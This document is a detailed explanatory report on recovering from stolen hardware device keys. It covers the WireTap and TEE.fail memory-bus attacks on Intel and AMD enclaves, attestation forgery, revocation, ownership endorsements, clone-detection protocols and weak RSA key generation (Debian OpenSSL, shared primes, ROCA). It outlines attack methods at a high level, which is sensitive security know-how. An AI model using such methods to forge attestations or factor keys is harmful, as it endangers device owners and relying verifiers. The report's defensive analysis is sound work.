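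Suppose the timer starts at one day and the server never extends it to more than a day ahead. An attacker who got a boot ticket and an extension just before the compromise was discovered could run for another day, use the ticket to survive one reset, and run for a second day. CIDER would take control permanently after about 48 hours. A shorter timer reduces this delay but requires more frequent contact with the server.

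Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on three small computers costing about $15 to $240. With a boot ticket, CIDER added 0.27 seconds to startup on the most expensive computer and 4.34 seconds on the cheapest. Starting up and installing a 4-kilobyte patch took 15.6 to 30.2 seconds. CIDER slowed the computers by less than 1% on average, even when they fetched an extension every minute. The computers needed some extra hardware, including a timer that Xu and colleagues estimated could cost less than $1.

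These results are encouraging for honest owners who lose control of their devices to a remote attacker. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no physical access, the server is secure, and nobody can block the network indefinitely. During a network outage, a device may wait or start a limited safe mode. An elevator, for example, could keep running without remote diagnostics.

CIDER's signed extensions work much like an expiring licence, but an owner who wanted to keep the old firmware could defeat the tested design by disconnecting its timer, which was a separate board connected by wires.

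*GAROTA* (2021) extends the idea of an unblockable timer to other hardware events. A network message or a signal on an input pin can also make a small device run protected code, even if an attacker controls the rest of its software.

### Caliptra's chain of identities

Caliptra is an open-source security component that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips, including processors and AI accelerators. Its partners include Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that publishes it. The current specification, revision 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, derives four main keys:

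| Key | What it adds to the derivation | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | The root secret | The manufacturer |
| Local device identity | Secret material added by the owner | The initial identity |
| First firmware key | Hash of the first firmware layer, debug settings and the owner's public key | The local identity |
| Runtime key | Hash of the main Caliptra firmware | The first firmware key |

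Caliptra's permanent code computes the first three keys but passes only the third to the firmware. So if an attacker steals the first firmware layer's secret, a patch can replace that secret without changing either device identity. In the camera example, by contrast, layer 1 held the identity key itself.

A Caliptra chip's initial identity cannot be renewed, and its certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999. To reduce owners' dependence on this identity, the chip has two 16-byte fuse slots for what CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy. When an owner fills a slot, the chip has a new local identity after its next reset.

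Suppose someone copies a chip's root secret in the factory, and a data centre then buys the chip. The data centre fills a slot with another secret, restarts the chip and records the new local identity. The thief doesn't know the added secret, so they can't compute that identity or the keys above it.

The thief can still use the initial identity to certify a local identity of their own. When the data centre registers the chip, it must make sure that the new public key comes from the chip and not from someone intercepting the connection. The initial identity's signature doesn't prove this, because the thief can produce it too. After registration, the data centre should accept only the recorded local identity.

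A verifier outside the data centre that relies only on the manufacturer's certificates would still accept the thief's version. It could ask the data centre for a list of registered identities, but then it has to trust the data centre. Field entropy therefore protects an honest owner against theft in the supply chain, but gives little protection to a verifier that does not trust the owner.

The two slots are also soon used up, and CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to have any left. The chip keeps working, but the new owner can't give it a fresh identity in this way. There is also no general service for revoking local identities, so owners have to either keep a list of the identities they accept or revoke an authority further up the chain. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, which covers another open security chip, also expects owners to keep a registry to act on the manufacturer's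 revocations.

Owners can also issue their own certificates for Caliptra's keys. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, points out that certifying the local identity protects an operator even if someone physically extracted the root secret in the supply chain. This certificate remains valid after firmware updates. A certificate for the runtime key would also attest to particular firmware, but the operator would have to replace it after every update to that firmware.

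Caliptra's developers are working on a way to renew identities without using up many fuses. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced an October 2026 talk in which two Microsoft engineers would present a "certificate refresh" that creates a new, cryptographically separate identity from secrets inside the chip. If a root secret were stolen, the refresh could help only if the new identity depended on something the thief didn't have.

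Caliptra's core doesn't force a compromised chip to run a patch. CHIPS Alliance leaves updates and recovery to a larger version of Caliptra or a separate security chip, reasoning that an attacker with physical access can easily disable them wherever they are implemented.

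## What can be done when a key is taken by physical attack?

A manufacturer can revoke a key stolen by physical attack once it has identified the key, but it can't patch today's server chips to prevent the theft. Two attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how cheap such thefts have become. Since then, some verifiers have begun checking who has the machine as well as what software it runs.

### What WireTap and TEE.fail achieved

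On 30 September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that extracts signing keys from Intel servers that use SGX and DDR4, an older type of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the equipment cost less than $1,000 and the attack took less than 45 minutes. The researchers demonstrated it against four blockchain networks. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received its consensus seed. The Hacker News (2025) quotes their warning that an attacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection.

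Four weeks later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory and also defeats TDX. They again spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted the PCK, the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, from machines rated "UpToDate" in Intel's data. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received the highest rating.

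In the cost model, R and c are now both low for these processors, and a forger needs only one key.

On AMD's newest server chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted only a signing key that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, not the chip's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

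Better protection for attestation keys would not have been enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from Secret Network's protected program and used it to obtain the network's master key without forging any attestation.

### Why NVIDIA's protection failed too

NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection of a TEE to work done on its AI chips. A customer who sends private data to such a system needs to know that the AI chip is genuine and in its protected mode, which the chip attests with its own key. The customer also needs to know that the software passing data to the chip is running inside a TEE, which only the processor can attest.

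The customer's check of the AI chip also depends on the processor's attestation. Software in the protected virtual machine checks the chip, and the customer trusts that software because the processor has attested to it. If the processor's attestation is false, the software can present an attestation from an AI chip somewhere else.

With dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running applications inside TDX, Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a code notebook and a language model chat, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The attack relied on a stolen Intel key, so revoking the AI chip's certificate would not have fixed the cause.

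### Why Intel and AMD plan no fix

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position and says it plans no mitigations.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these systems are supposed to protect against physical access. Intel and AMD had already said that their server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator to guard the machines. But many blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home, and use TEEs so that nobody has to trust its owner. The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it leaves these networks without the protection they thought they had.

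A patch can't help because the weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory. A server chip that writes the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result both times. Intel told the researchers that new microcode can't change this on current processors. The older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version handles up to 1 TB. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

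TCB recovery doesn't help either, because it moves machines from a flawed version to a safe one, and here even fully patched machines are vulnerable. Intel could raise the version number and give every machine a new PCK. A thief who had only brief access to a server couldn't compute the new key, but an attacker who owns the server could extract it the same way as the old one. Verifiers also couldn't exclude vulnerable machines by rejecting older versions.

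### The November 2025 revocation

The TEE.fail team ran a public bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine key they had extracted. An Intel attestation normally includes the certificate, so anyone who examined a fake could see which key to revoke.

Intel revoked the stolen key and asked verifiers to make sure their revocation list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after TEE.fail became public. A verifier that keeps each list for 30 days could have accepted forged attestations until 9 December.

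The sample checking tool that came with the bot still used the old list, so someone who tried only this tool could wrongly conclude that the revocation had failed.

This case was unusually easy because the researchers used the key openly. In its notice, Intel asks anyone who suspects that a genuine key is being misused to report it. The revocation stopped only one key, and an attacker with the same equipment could take another from a different server.

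### Giving an honest owner's machine a new identity

Suppose a data centre discovers that an intruder had access to one of its servers and may have copied the PCK. The owner wants to keep using the server, but verifiers can no longer tell its attestations from the intruder's.

For servers that can hold several processors, Intel documents a factory reset that gives the machine a new identity. The processors in such a server share random platform keys, which they generate when the machine is first assembled. The PCK comes from these keys and not directly from the fuses. The reset works like this:

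1. The owner selects the reset in the BIOS settings, which deletes the stored platform keys.
2. When the server restarts, the processors generate new random platform keys. Each processor encrypts them for storage with its own permanent hardware key.
3. Each processor signs a description of the new platform, using a key derived from its hardware key.
4. Intel's registration service checks that all the processors are genuine and that it hasn't revoked any of them. It can then issue certificates for the new PCK.

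Resetting the platform keys creates what Intel calls a new platform instance. The intruder can't compute the new PCK from the old one, because the new platform keys are random. TCB recovery, by contrast, keeps the same platform instance and adds keys for a higher version. SGX also uses the platform keys to encrypt stored data, so the owner has to move that data elsewhere before the reset or lose it.

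Intel describes the reset as a way to retire or reuse machines, not as a remedy for a stolen key, and doesn't mention revoking the old instance's certificate. If that certificate stays valid, the intruder can go on forging attestations in the old instance's name, so the owner would need to report the theft to Intel as well as resetting the machine. Intel would then have to revoke the old PCK certificate rather than the processors' registration certificates, because revoking the latter would prevent the server from registering again after the reset.

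In machines designed for a single processor, the PCK comes from the processor's permanent hardware key, so a reset has no random keys to replace.

A user named Elod posted *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* on Intel's forum, asking which recovery methods Intel supports, how long they take, and when verifiers would start to reject the stolen key. The thread shows 244 views and no replies.

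Elod was particularly worried about second-hand processors. A seller could extract a key, sell the processor, and use the key months or years later. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset machines when they deploy them, which would give the buyer a PCK that the seller doesn't have. Chuang and colleagues report extracting the PCK, not the hardware key, so a reset should work against a seller who used their attack, but probably not against one who had somehow obtained the hardware key.

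Even a successful reset protects only verifiers that require the buyer's new identity. A verifier that accepts any up-to-date Intel machine will also accept the seller's forgeries, unless Intel has revoked the old certificate. Elod also asked whether an owner could inspect a server, renew its keys and then lock it away. That seems sound if nobody can reach the server afterwards, but verifiers would need a way to know the owner had done it.

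### Checking who has the machine

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that attestation certifies what code a machine is running but not where the machine is. A machine in a guarded data centre and one in an attacker's garage can give identical attestations. If a trustworthy organisation vouches that the machine is in its possession, a verifier has some reason to believe that nobody has physically attacked it.

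Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular platform instance belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The verifier compares the instance identifier in the endorsement with the one in the machine's attestation.

Suppose a cloud company endorses a server with the identifier 7f, and an attacker owns a server with the identifier c4. The attacker extracts the PCK from c4 and forges a report that this server is running the customer's software. Intel's certificate for the stolen key contains c4, and the attacker can't change that without invalidating Intel's signature. The cloud company has never endorsed c4. The attacker could present the published endorsement for 7f, but the identifiers wouldn't match. The attack would need a key from a server that the cloud company has endorsed.

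The platform instance's identifier changes after a factory reset, so a company selling a server can reset it to make the old endorsement useless. Each processor also has a permanent identifier. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, explains that the owner keeps an inventory of these permanent identifiers. Intel signs a statement of which processors belong to which platform instance, so the owner can recognise its own machine after a reset and endorse it again.

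The weak point is a machine that leaves the building without being reset. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed server and keep using its endorsement. Intel's format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter validity periods and suggest a separate signing authority for each group of machines, so that the owner can revoke a group at once.

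Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses ordinary certificates for the same purpose and covers AMD and Arm chips as well as Intel's. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its chips and publishes its own revocation list, so it doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer to act. In tests on rented Intel servers, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

Flashbots developed data-center execution assurance, which adds a second attestation from a Trusted Platform Module that the data centre's operator vouches for. The protected virtual machine includes a hash of the module's key in its attestation, and the verifier checks that both attestations contain the same startup measurements. The scheme can also provide evidence about the software that runs the host machine, which Intel's endorsement doesn't cover. However, the cloud company has to give customers access to the module, and not all cloud companies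 do. Sakurai cites response times of about 300 to 550 milliseconds for the module.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared registry of hardware for operators who can't or won't sign endorsements themselves. (Flashbots also uses "proof of cloud" as a general term for all these methods.) According to Sakurai, several independent organisations manage the registry, and a majority must approve each addition.

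### What was in use in 2026

Intel's endorsements were still at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced the first version of the tool on Intel's forum. That version could extract a machine's identifiers but not yet sign an endorsement. By July 2026, Bronk and colleagues listed open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written before those tools were complete, found no hosting company using the system. It suggested that companies were waiting for Intel to include endorsements in the attestation itself, because they might otherwise have to build everything twice.

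The large cloud companies have their own ways to show that an attestation comes from their machines. Microsoft's attestations for protected virtual machines include a certificate chain that shows the machine is in its cloud. Amazon signs attestations for its Nitro system directly, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. AMD supplies some cloud companies with a separate signing key whose certificate names the company, but Sakurai doubts that AMD would offer this to other organisations.

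Google had no such evidence for TDX when the survey appeared. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* now describes a public registry where a verifier can look up the identifier from a machine's Intel certificate. The entry shows where the machine is and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Flashbots has added the check to its verification software, although it would prefer Intel's endorsements because any hosting company could issue them.

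Flashbots had tried execution assurance only as a prototype on Google's cloud. The Proof of Cloud Alliance planned three levels of checking, but only the first was operating. At this level, people verify in person that a provider controls a particular processor, which would be hard to do for many machines.

### Does this only replace trust in the chip with trust in its operator?

A reader of the survey asked whether its argument meant that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement addresses this problem. Flashbots argues that customers were already trusting the data centre's operator, and that an endorsement at least identifies the operator.

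The customer depends on the operator's guards, staff and honesty to prevent physical attacks, since an employee with the equipment might need only about 15 minutes with a server. The TEE still protects the customer against other tenants, remote attackers and administrators who control the server's software but can't touch the hardware. A hospital that has a contract with a large cloud company loses little by relying on an endorsement, because it already depended on that company to guard the machines.

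The change matters more to networks that wanted to let anyone join. The survey found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted membership or began to do so. Secret Network, for example, now admits machines in Microsoft's cloud automatically, but other machines need individual approval or a vote.

Using several operators reduces some risks and increases others. When they all run the same computation, a single honest operator can expose a false result, but any operator can leak a secret that they all hold. A government could also order an operator to cooperate and forbid it from telling customers. The survey acknowledges that endorsements don't solve this.

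Endorsements help least when the verifier distrusts the owner, because the owner can endorse a machine it has already attacked. The verifier would then need someone independent to vouch for the machine and ensure that the owner couldn't tamper with it later. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's witnesses vouch for machines, but its planned continuous monitoring system wasn't yet in operation.

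## How would anyone notice that a device key has been copied?

Intel could tell which key to revoke from the public TEE.fail service, but a careful thief would keep the theft secret. Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, point out that nobody can detect a theft if the thief never visibly uses the secret. Other parties also can't detect it if the owner stops using the key and the thief behaves exactly as the owner would have. The theft becomes detectable when the thief does something that conflicts with what the original device does or could do.

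### Signs that a key has more than one holder

A verifier, or a group of verifiers that pool their records, can look for:

- one identity in two places at once
- two attestations too far apart for the device to have travelled between them
- more work than one chip could do
- a counter that runs backwards
- firmware claims that contradict the device's record

*Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) gives the example of a mobile phone account used in New York and, 20 minutes later, in Los Angeles. A single phone would have had to travel about 3,900 km at 11,700 km/h.

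A device's network address is weak evidence of its location, because its owner can route traffic through another machine. Response times are harder to fake. Suppose two servers 4,000 km apart challenge the same identity at once, and each receives a signed answer within 5 milliseconds. Light travels 1,500 km in that time, so allowing for the round trip, each answer came from within 750 km of the server that challenged it, and one chip can't have signed both. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe using similar time limits to detect answers relayed over long distances. The test is less precise for slow chips, since each millisecond allowed for signing adds 150 km to the possible distance.

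Verifiers can suspect that a key has been copied when its attestations cover more work than one chip could do. A chip that can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in a day. If verifiers receive attestations under its key for 3 × 10²⁰ operations in one day, either at least four chips shared the key or some of the claims are false.

Firmware claims can help reveal a copied key if the chip has an anti-rollback mechanism, which stops it from returning to older firmware. A report of version 6 on Monday and version 5 on Tuesday then suggests that two machines are signing with the same key, or that someone has defeated the mechanism.

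### Counters and evolving secrets

FIDO login tokens can include a signature counter in every login and raise it each time they sign. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for these tokens, a website stores the last value it received and compares it with the next one. A value that is no higher than the stored one is a warning that the key may have been copied. This check is for login keys, but a verifier could check an attestation key the same way.

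Suppose a website has stored the value 40. After message 1, a thief copies the token's key and counter.

| Message | Sender | Counter sent | Value stored before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 41 | 40 | Accepted |
| 2 | Clone | 42 | 41 | Accepted |
| 3 | Clone | 43 | 42 | Accepted |
| 4 | Original | 42 | 43 | Conflict |
| 5 | Clone | 44 | 43 | Accepted, unless the website has locked the account |

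Here the honest owner triggers the warning. The website can't tell which device is the original, and W3C notes that a malfunction or messages processed out of order can cause the same conflict. *Signature counters* (2023), a post on security engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, explains why just rejecting message 4 is pointless. The owner will assume a temporary glitch and retry until the counter is high enough, and a thief in the same position would do the same. A website can also make things worse by storing the lower value after a conflict, a risk that Firstyear (2021) raised in a W3C discussion.

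If the owner loses the token after message 1, message 4 never arrives. The website receives 41, 42, 43 and 44, so it does not detect the clone.

With an evolving secret, the verifier gives the device a new random number at each contact and expects it back at the next. A thief can't predict these numbers, whereas the next value of a counter is predictable. Once either the original or the clone reports, the other has an outdated number and sets off an alarm when it reports. *Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* (Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues, 2009) tested this on RFID tags, cheap radio chips that identify goods or open doors. The test used 32-bit numbers, which a forger has about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing, and the extra exchange took about half a second per tag. As with counters, an alarm doesn't show which tag is the copy, so someone has to inspect both.

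Both methods work only if the original and the clone report independently. An owner who extracts the key from their own chip can switch the original off, or have one program sign for all the copies and keep track of the latest counter or secret. Verifiers would then receive a single consistent sequence, and could detect the copies only by their locations, workload or other claims.

### What a protocol can prove

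Milner and colleagues worked out when an alarm is reliable enough to justify automatic revocation. They call a detection protocol sound if the following holds in every possible run:

alarm about key k ⇒ someone has compromised k

They prove that a sound alarm requires the people or machines checking to have reached a state that could not have arisen without a compromise. Otherwise, an honest run could produce the same state and the alarm would be false. The evidence can take three forms:

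- a message that no honest device would send
- messages that are each possible but contradict each other, such as two with the same counter value
- a message that only a particular party could have caused, when that party knows it did not

A verifier still has to look for this evidence. The third form needs an honest owner to keep a record of the device's attestations and compare it with what verifiers received, so it doesn't help if the owner is the one who stole the key.

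Another weakness of a counter is that it records only how many messages the two sides have exchanged, not what they contained. An attacker with both sides' keys can impersonate each to the other until their counters match again. Milner and colleagues fix this with a hash chain, in which each message includes a hash of the random numbers from earlier messages. The attacker can't remove an entry once either side has added it.

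They also designed a protocol for the identity cards of US defence personnel. Each time a card opens a door, it commits to a secret that it will use the next time. Suppose a thief copies a card on Monday. If the owner uses the original on Tuesday, the clone fails on Wednesday and sets off an alarm. If the thief uses the clone first, it opens the door, and the alarm goes off only when the owner next uses the original.

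Milner and colleagues verified these properties with Tamarin, an automated proof tool. The proofs assume that the cryptography is unbreakable and that no device runs two sessions with the same partner at once. The simple counter protocol is sound only if the attacker doesn't have the key of the party that keeps the counter.

The protocols also require both sides to keep accurate records, which can be difficult. If a device restarts from old data, as in Das and colleagues' tests, it may reuse sequence numbers, and a verifier could mistake it for a clone.

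### Cloned phones, tags and login tokens

In the 1990s, American mobile phones broadcast their identifying numbers unencrypted. Thieves could copy the numbers into another phone with fairly cheap equipment, and the customer received the bill. Fawcett and Provost used call records from the New York area to test ways of detecting this fraud. Each test covered 5,000 days of account use, a fifth of them with fraud. They assigned a cost of $5 to each false alarm and 40 cents to each minute of fraud that a method missed.

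| Method | Days classified correctly | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| Unusually high use | 88% | $6,938 |
| Automatically learned signs of unusual behaviour | 92% | $5,403 |

Overlapping calls and impossible travel were reliable signs of fraud, but judging by the figures, they appeared on only about a tenth of the days with fraud. These checks work worst for customers who rarely make calls, since the thief's calls seldom conflict with theirs. Similarly, a key copied from a server that attests every few minutes would produce more conflicts than one copied from a phone kept for emergencies.

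Phone companies made more progress by preventing cloned phones from connecting. Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile (1997) reported a 70% fall in fraud after it introduced cryptographic authentication and equipment that recognises each phone's radio signal. RCR Wireless (1999) credited the same two measures and newer digital networks with reducing cloning across the industry.

Lehtonen and colleagues used a real log of door-access cards to estimate how well evolving secrets would expose cloned RFID tags. A clone used two hours after the copying would have had a 41% chance of setting off an alarm immediately, because the owner might have used the original by then. After 24 hours the chance was 72%. People used their cards again in 99.15% of cases, which would eventually have exposed the clone. A system that looked for unusual behaviour in the same log caught 76% of simulated clones, with a false-alarm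 rate of 8%. If 1% of scans came from clones, fewer than one in eleven of its alarms would be real.

Evolving secrets do worse when records are incomplete. In *Tailing RFID Tags for Clone Detection*, Zanetti, Capkun and Juels simulated supply chains in which more than 60% of the tags' histories had gaps or errors. Lehtonen's method detected 89% of clones but had a false-alarm rate of 32%. In their proposed method, each reader adds a random symbol to a short "tail" stored on the tag, which lets the checker allow for missing records. This detected 93% of clones with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. When no false alarms were allowed, it detected 80%, compared with 37% for Lehtonen's.

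The method also depends on honest readers. In a simulated chain of 15 companies, it detected 74% of clones when the counterfeiter controlled three companies and 6% when they controlled 12.

FIDO's counters have a poor record. According to ImperialViolet, Langley has never heard of anyone catching an attack with one, and when he has seen websites check the counter, they have treated a conflict as a temporary error. Langley (2017) had already called counters an unreliable, noisy signal and proposed removing them from the standard. Login keys synced between devices don't use counters, because the devices would have to agree on a single value.

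### Ten false alarms a day

Suppose a manufacturer monitors 1 million devices, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm on any given day:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false alarms a day

Suppose the system raises 3,650 false alarms a year. If thieves clone 12 devices a year and the system catches every one, only about one alarm in 305 is real.

The manufacturer could wait for two different warning signs before acting. If false alarms from the two signs were independent, the chance of both occurring on the same device would be 1 in 10 billion a day, or about one false alarm every 27 years across the whole fleet. But a single fault can cause both. Fawcett and Provost found calls that appeared to overlap because a call had dropped and reconnected through a neighbouring cell whose clock disagreed with the first cell's. A wrong clock can also make an ordinary journey look impossibly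 fast. Waiting for a second sign would also miss more real clones.

### Who should have to prove what?

If the manufacturer revoked keys automatically after every alarm, it would cut off thousands of honest devices a year. Attackers could also cause alarms on purpose. Lehtonen and colleagues describe how someone near an authorised reader could impersonate a genuine tag once, which would make the genuine tag set off an alarm at its next scan.

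The burden of proof should depend on how strong the evidence is and who can investigate. An alarm from a sound protocol shows that someone has compromised the key, so the manufacturer should revoke it, even if the owner is blameless, and help the owner get a new one. An unusual pattern is much weaker evidence, so the manufacturer should investigate before it revokes a phone's key. The manufacturer may have records from many verifiers, whereas the phone's owner can't prove that no copy exists. Phone companies handled disputed bills in a similar way. Fawcett and Provost report that when a company and a customer disagreed about the dates of the fraud, the company usually accepted the customer's version.

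A verifier can be stricter while the investigation continues. For instance, a hospital can withhold patient records from a server whose key may have been copied. A verifier can also reasonably expect more proof from a data centre than from a phone's owner, because the data centre's staff can show the chip to an inspector and explain its records. This is most justified when the data centre's owner would profit from copying the key.

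### Detection and privacy

Someone can notice that two machines share a key only by receiving attestations from both and recognising that the same key signed them. If 50 machines share a key and each sends one attestation a day to a different verifier, no verifier has reason for suspicion. A shared log would reveal the copies, but it would also record which services every honest device used and when.

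EPID's signatures are unlinkable, so nobody can compile such a log. Even without a log, signature counters can compromise privacy. Many tokens use a single counter for all websites, and ImperialViolet warns that websites could compare values to recognise the same token.

Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, offer a partial solution. A device can authenticate anonymously up to n times in each period, such as a day, but exceeding the limit reveals its identity. The device computes n single-use tokens for each period from a secret. Every token has a serial number, which verifiers can share without learning which device it came from. The verifier also sends a random challenge R, and the device answers, in simplified form:

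answer = identity + R × mask

The mask is a secret number that belongs to that token. A single answer is consistent with any identity, but two answers to different challenges from the same token are enough to solve for it. If the identity is 7 and the mask is 5, a challenge of 2 gives 7 + 2 × 5 = 17, and a challenge of 3 gives 7 + 3 × 5 = 22. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives the mask, 5, so the identity is 17 − 2 × 5 = 7. A zero-knowledge proof stops the device from making up its answers.

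With 24 tokens a day, a chip could attest every hour. Ten copies that each attested every hour would need 240 tokens a day, so they would have to reuse some and reveal the identity. But copies that coordinated to use no more than 24 tokens a day between them could avoid detection. The scheme therefore limits how much a thief can do with one key, but can't guarantee that anyone will notice the theft.

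Camenisch and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates a fixed number of accidental repeats, for example by a sensor that resets and loses its record of having already reported. Beyond that number, verifiers recover the identity of the device whose key the thief copied, so an honest owner can lose their anonymity because of the theft.

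## Can millions of per-device keys fail at once?

Per-device keys confine a theft to one device only if the thief can't work out the other keys. A flaw in the program that generates the keys can let an attacker compute every device's private key from its public key, even if no two keys are the same. The attacker can do this without access to the device, so the attack leaves no trace there.

This has happened several times with RSA, a widely used type of key. To make an RSA key, a device picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product:

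N = p × q

Anyone who can factor N, meaning recover p and q from it, can compute the private key. If the primes are well chosen and N is 2,048 bits long, nobody knows a practical way to factor it with existing computers.

### Debian's 32,768 process numbers

In September 2006 Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, began distributing a modified copy of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that many servers use to generate keys. The change was meant to stop warnings from a tool that checks how programs use memory. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains how it also removed nearly all the randomness from key generation.

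OpenSSL computes its random numbers from a pool of data, which it has to fill with unpredictable bytes. In simplified form, the change was:

before: new pool = mix(old pool, random bytes, number of bytes)

after: new pool = mix(old pool, number of bytes)

The number of bytes was usually the same every time a program ran, so it added nothing unpredictable. Almost the only input that still varied was the process number, one of 32,768 that the operating system could assign to a running program. If two similar servers generated their keys under process number 4812, they got the same key.

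The result also depended on the type of processor and some details of the software. Yilek and colleagues counted nine combinations, which gives 9 × 32,768 = 294,912 possible keys of each length. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days and look up the private key of any affected server. In the cost model, R is a few days of computing and c is almost zero, so this was a class break even though each server had generated its own key.

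Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, after Luciano Bello discovered it. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an engineer's account of coming across it nearly a year earlier and not reporting it.

Because there were so few possible keys, defenders could list them too. The Debian Wiki describes blacklists of weak keys and tools for checking keys against them. But the software patch only fixed how new keys were generated. Administrators also had to replace their existing keys and usually needed new certificates. Even then, an attacker could use the old key and certificate to fool anyone who didn't check a revocation list.

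Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily, starting four days after the announcement, and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 507 of them had switched to strong keys, 206 still had weak ones, and 38 had stopped responding. Earlier studies of serious flaws had found that administrators patched half the affected servers within about 10 to 20 days. Much of the improvement in this case may have come from certificates expiring. In 24 cases, certificate authorities issued a new certificate for the same weak key.

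Some weak keys lasted much longer. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 survey that found them on 31,111 remote-login servers, or 0.34% of those with RSA keys. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) reports 855 weak keys among 355,055 that organisations had published for signing email. Of the 855, 777 were copies of one key, and most of those copies traced back to a single email company. Anyone could have forged signed email from the affected domains, which included some belonging to Cisco and Oracle.

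Böck suspects that many organisations set up these keys in 2007 and never changed them, since the email standard doesn't require them to. The email provider Seznam at first dismissed the report because it no longer used the key. But the key was still published, so recipients would have accepted forgeries signed with it.

### Shared primes in network devices

Two devices can also have different keys that share one prime. A router that generates its key when first switched on may have collected very little randomness, so two routers may generate the same first prime, p. If they collect a little more randomness before generating the second prime, q, their second primes differ, and so do their public keys.

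Suppose one router has N = 323 and another has N = 391. Each number would be hard to factor if it were long enough, but their greatest common divisor is easy to find by repeated division:

391 = 1 × 323 + 68

323 = 4 × 68 + 51

68 = 1 × 51 + 17

51 = 3 × 17

The shared prime is 17, so the keys are 17 × 19 and 17 × 23. With real keys, each such calculation takes about 15 microseconds, according to Heninger.

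In 2012 two research groups collected public keys from across the internet and looked for shared primes. One calculation that year factored 16,715 RSA keys in an hour and a half, using about $5 of rented computing time. Amiet and Romailler (2018) used the same method on a larger collection and factored more than 210,000 keys. About 207,000 of these came from certificates, but only a few hundred of those certificates were still in use.

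Finding this flaw requires comparing a key with many others, so an owner can't find it by examining one key. A manufacturer could make that comparison before certifying its devices.

Other mistakes in choosing primes are visible in a single key. Böck (2024), in *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*, describes printers whose keys anyone could break with a method Pierre de Fermat devised more than 300 years ago, which works quickly when the primes p and q are close together.

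### ROCA and the structure of Infineon's primes

Infineon, a German chipmaker, sold security chips for identity cards, login tokens and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). In 2017 researchers announced that the chips' software library generated weak RSA keys, and had done so since at least 2012. They called their attack ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". It affected at least a billion chips, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). (RIA is Estonia's Information System Authority.)

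Nemec, Sýs and colleagues, in *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, give the form of the primes:

p = kM + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the smallest primes, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on. For a 2,048-bit key, it includes the first 126 primes, up to 701. The chip picks k and a at random. The formula saves time because p is never divisible by any of the primes in M, so the chip tests and discards fewer candidates.

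However, M is almost as long as p, which leaves little room for k, and there are only about 2^254 possible values of a. Together, k and a give about 300 bits of choice, compared with roughly 1,000 for an ordinary prime of this size.

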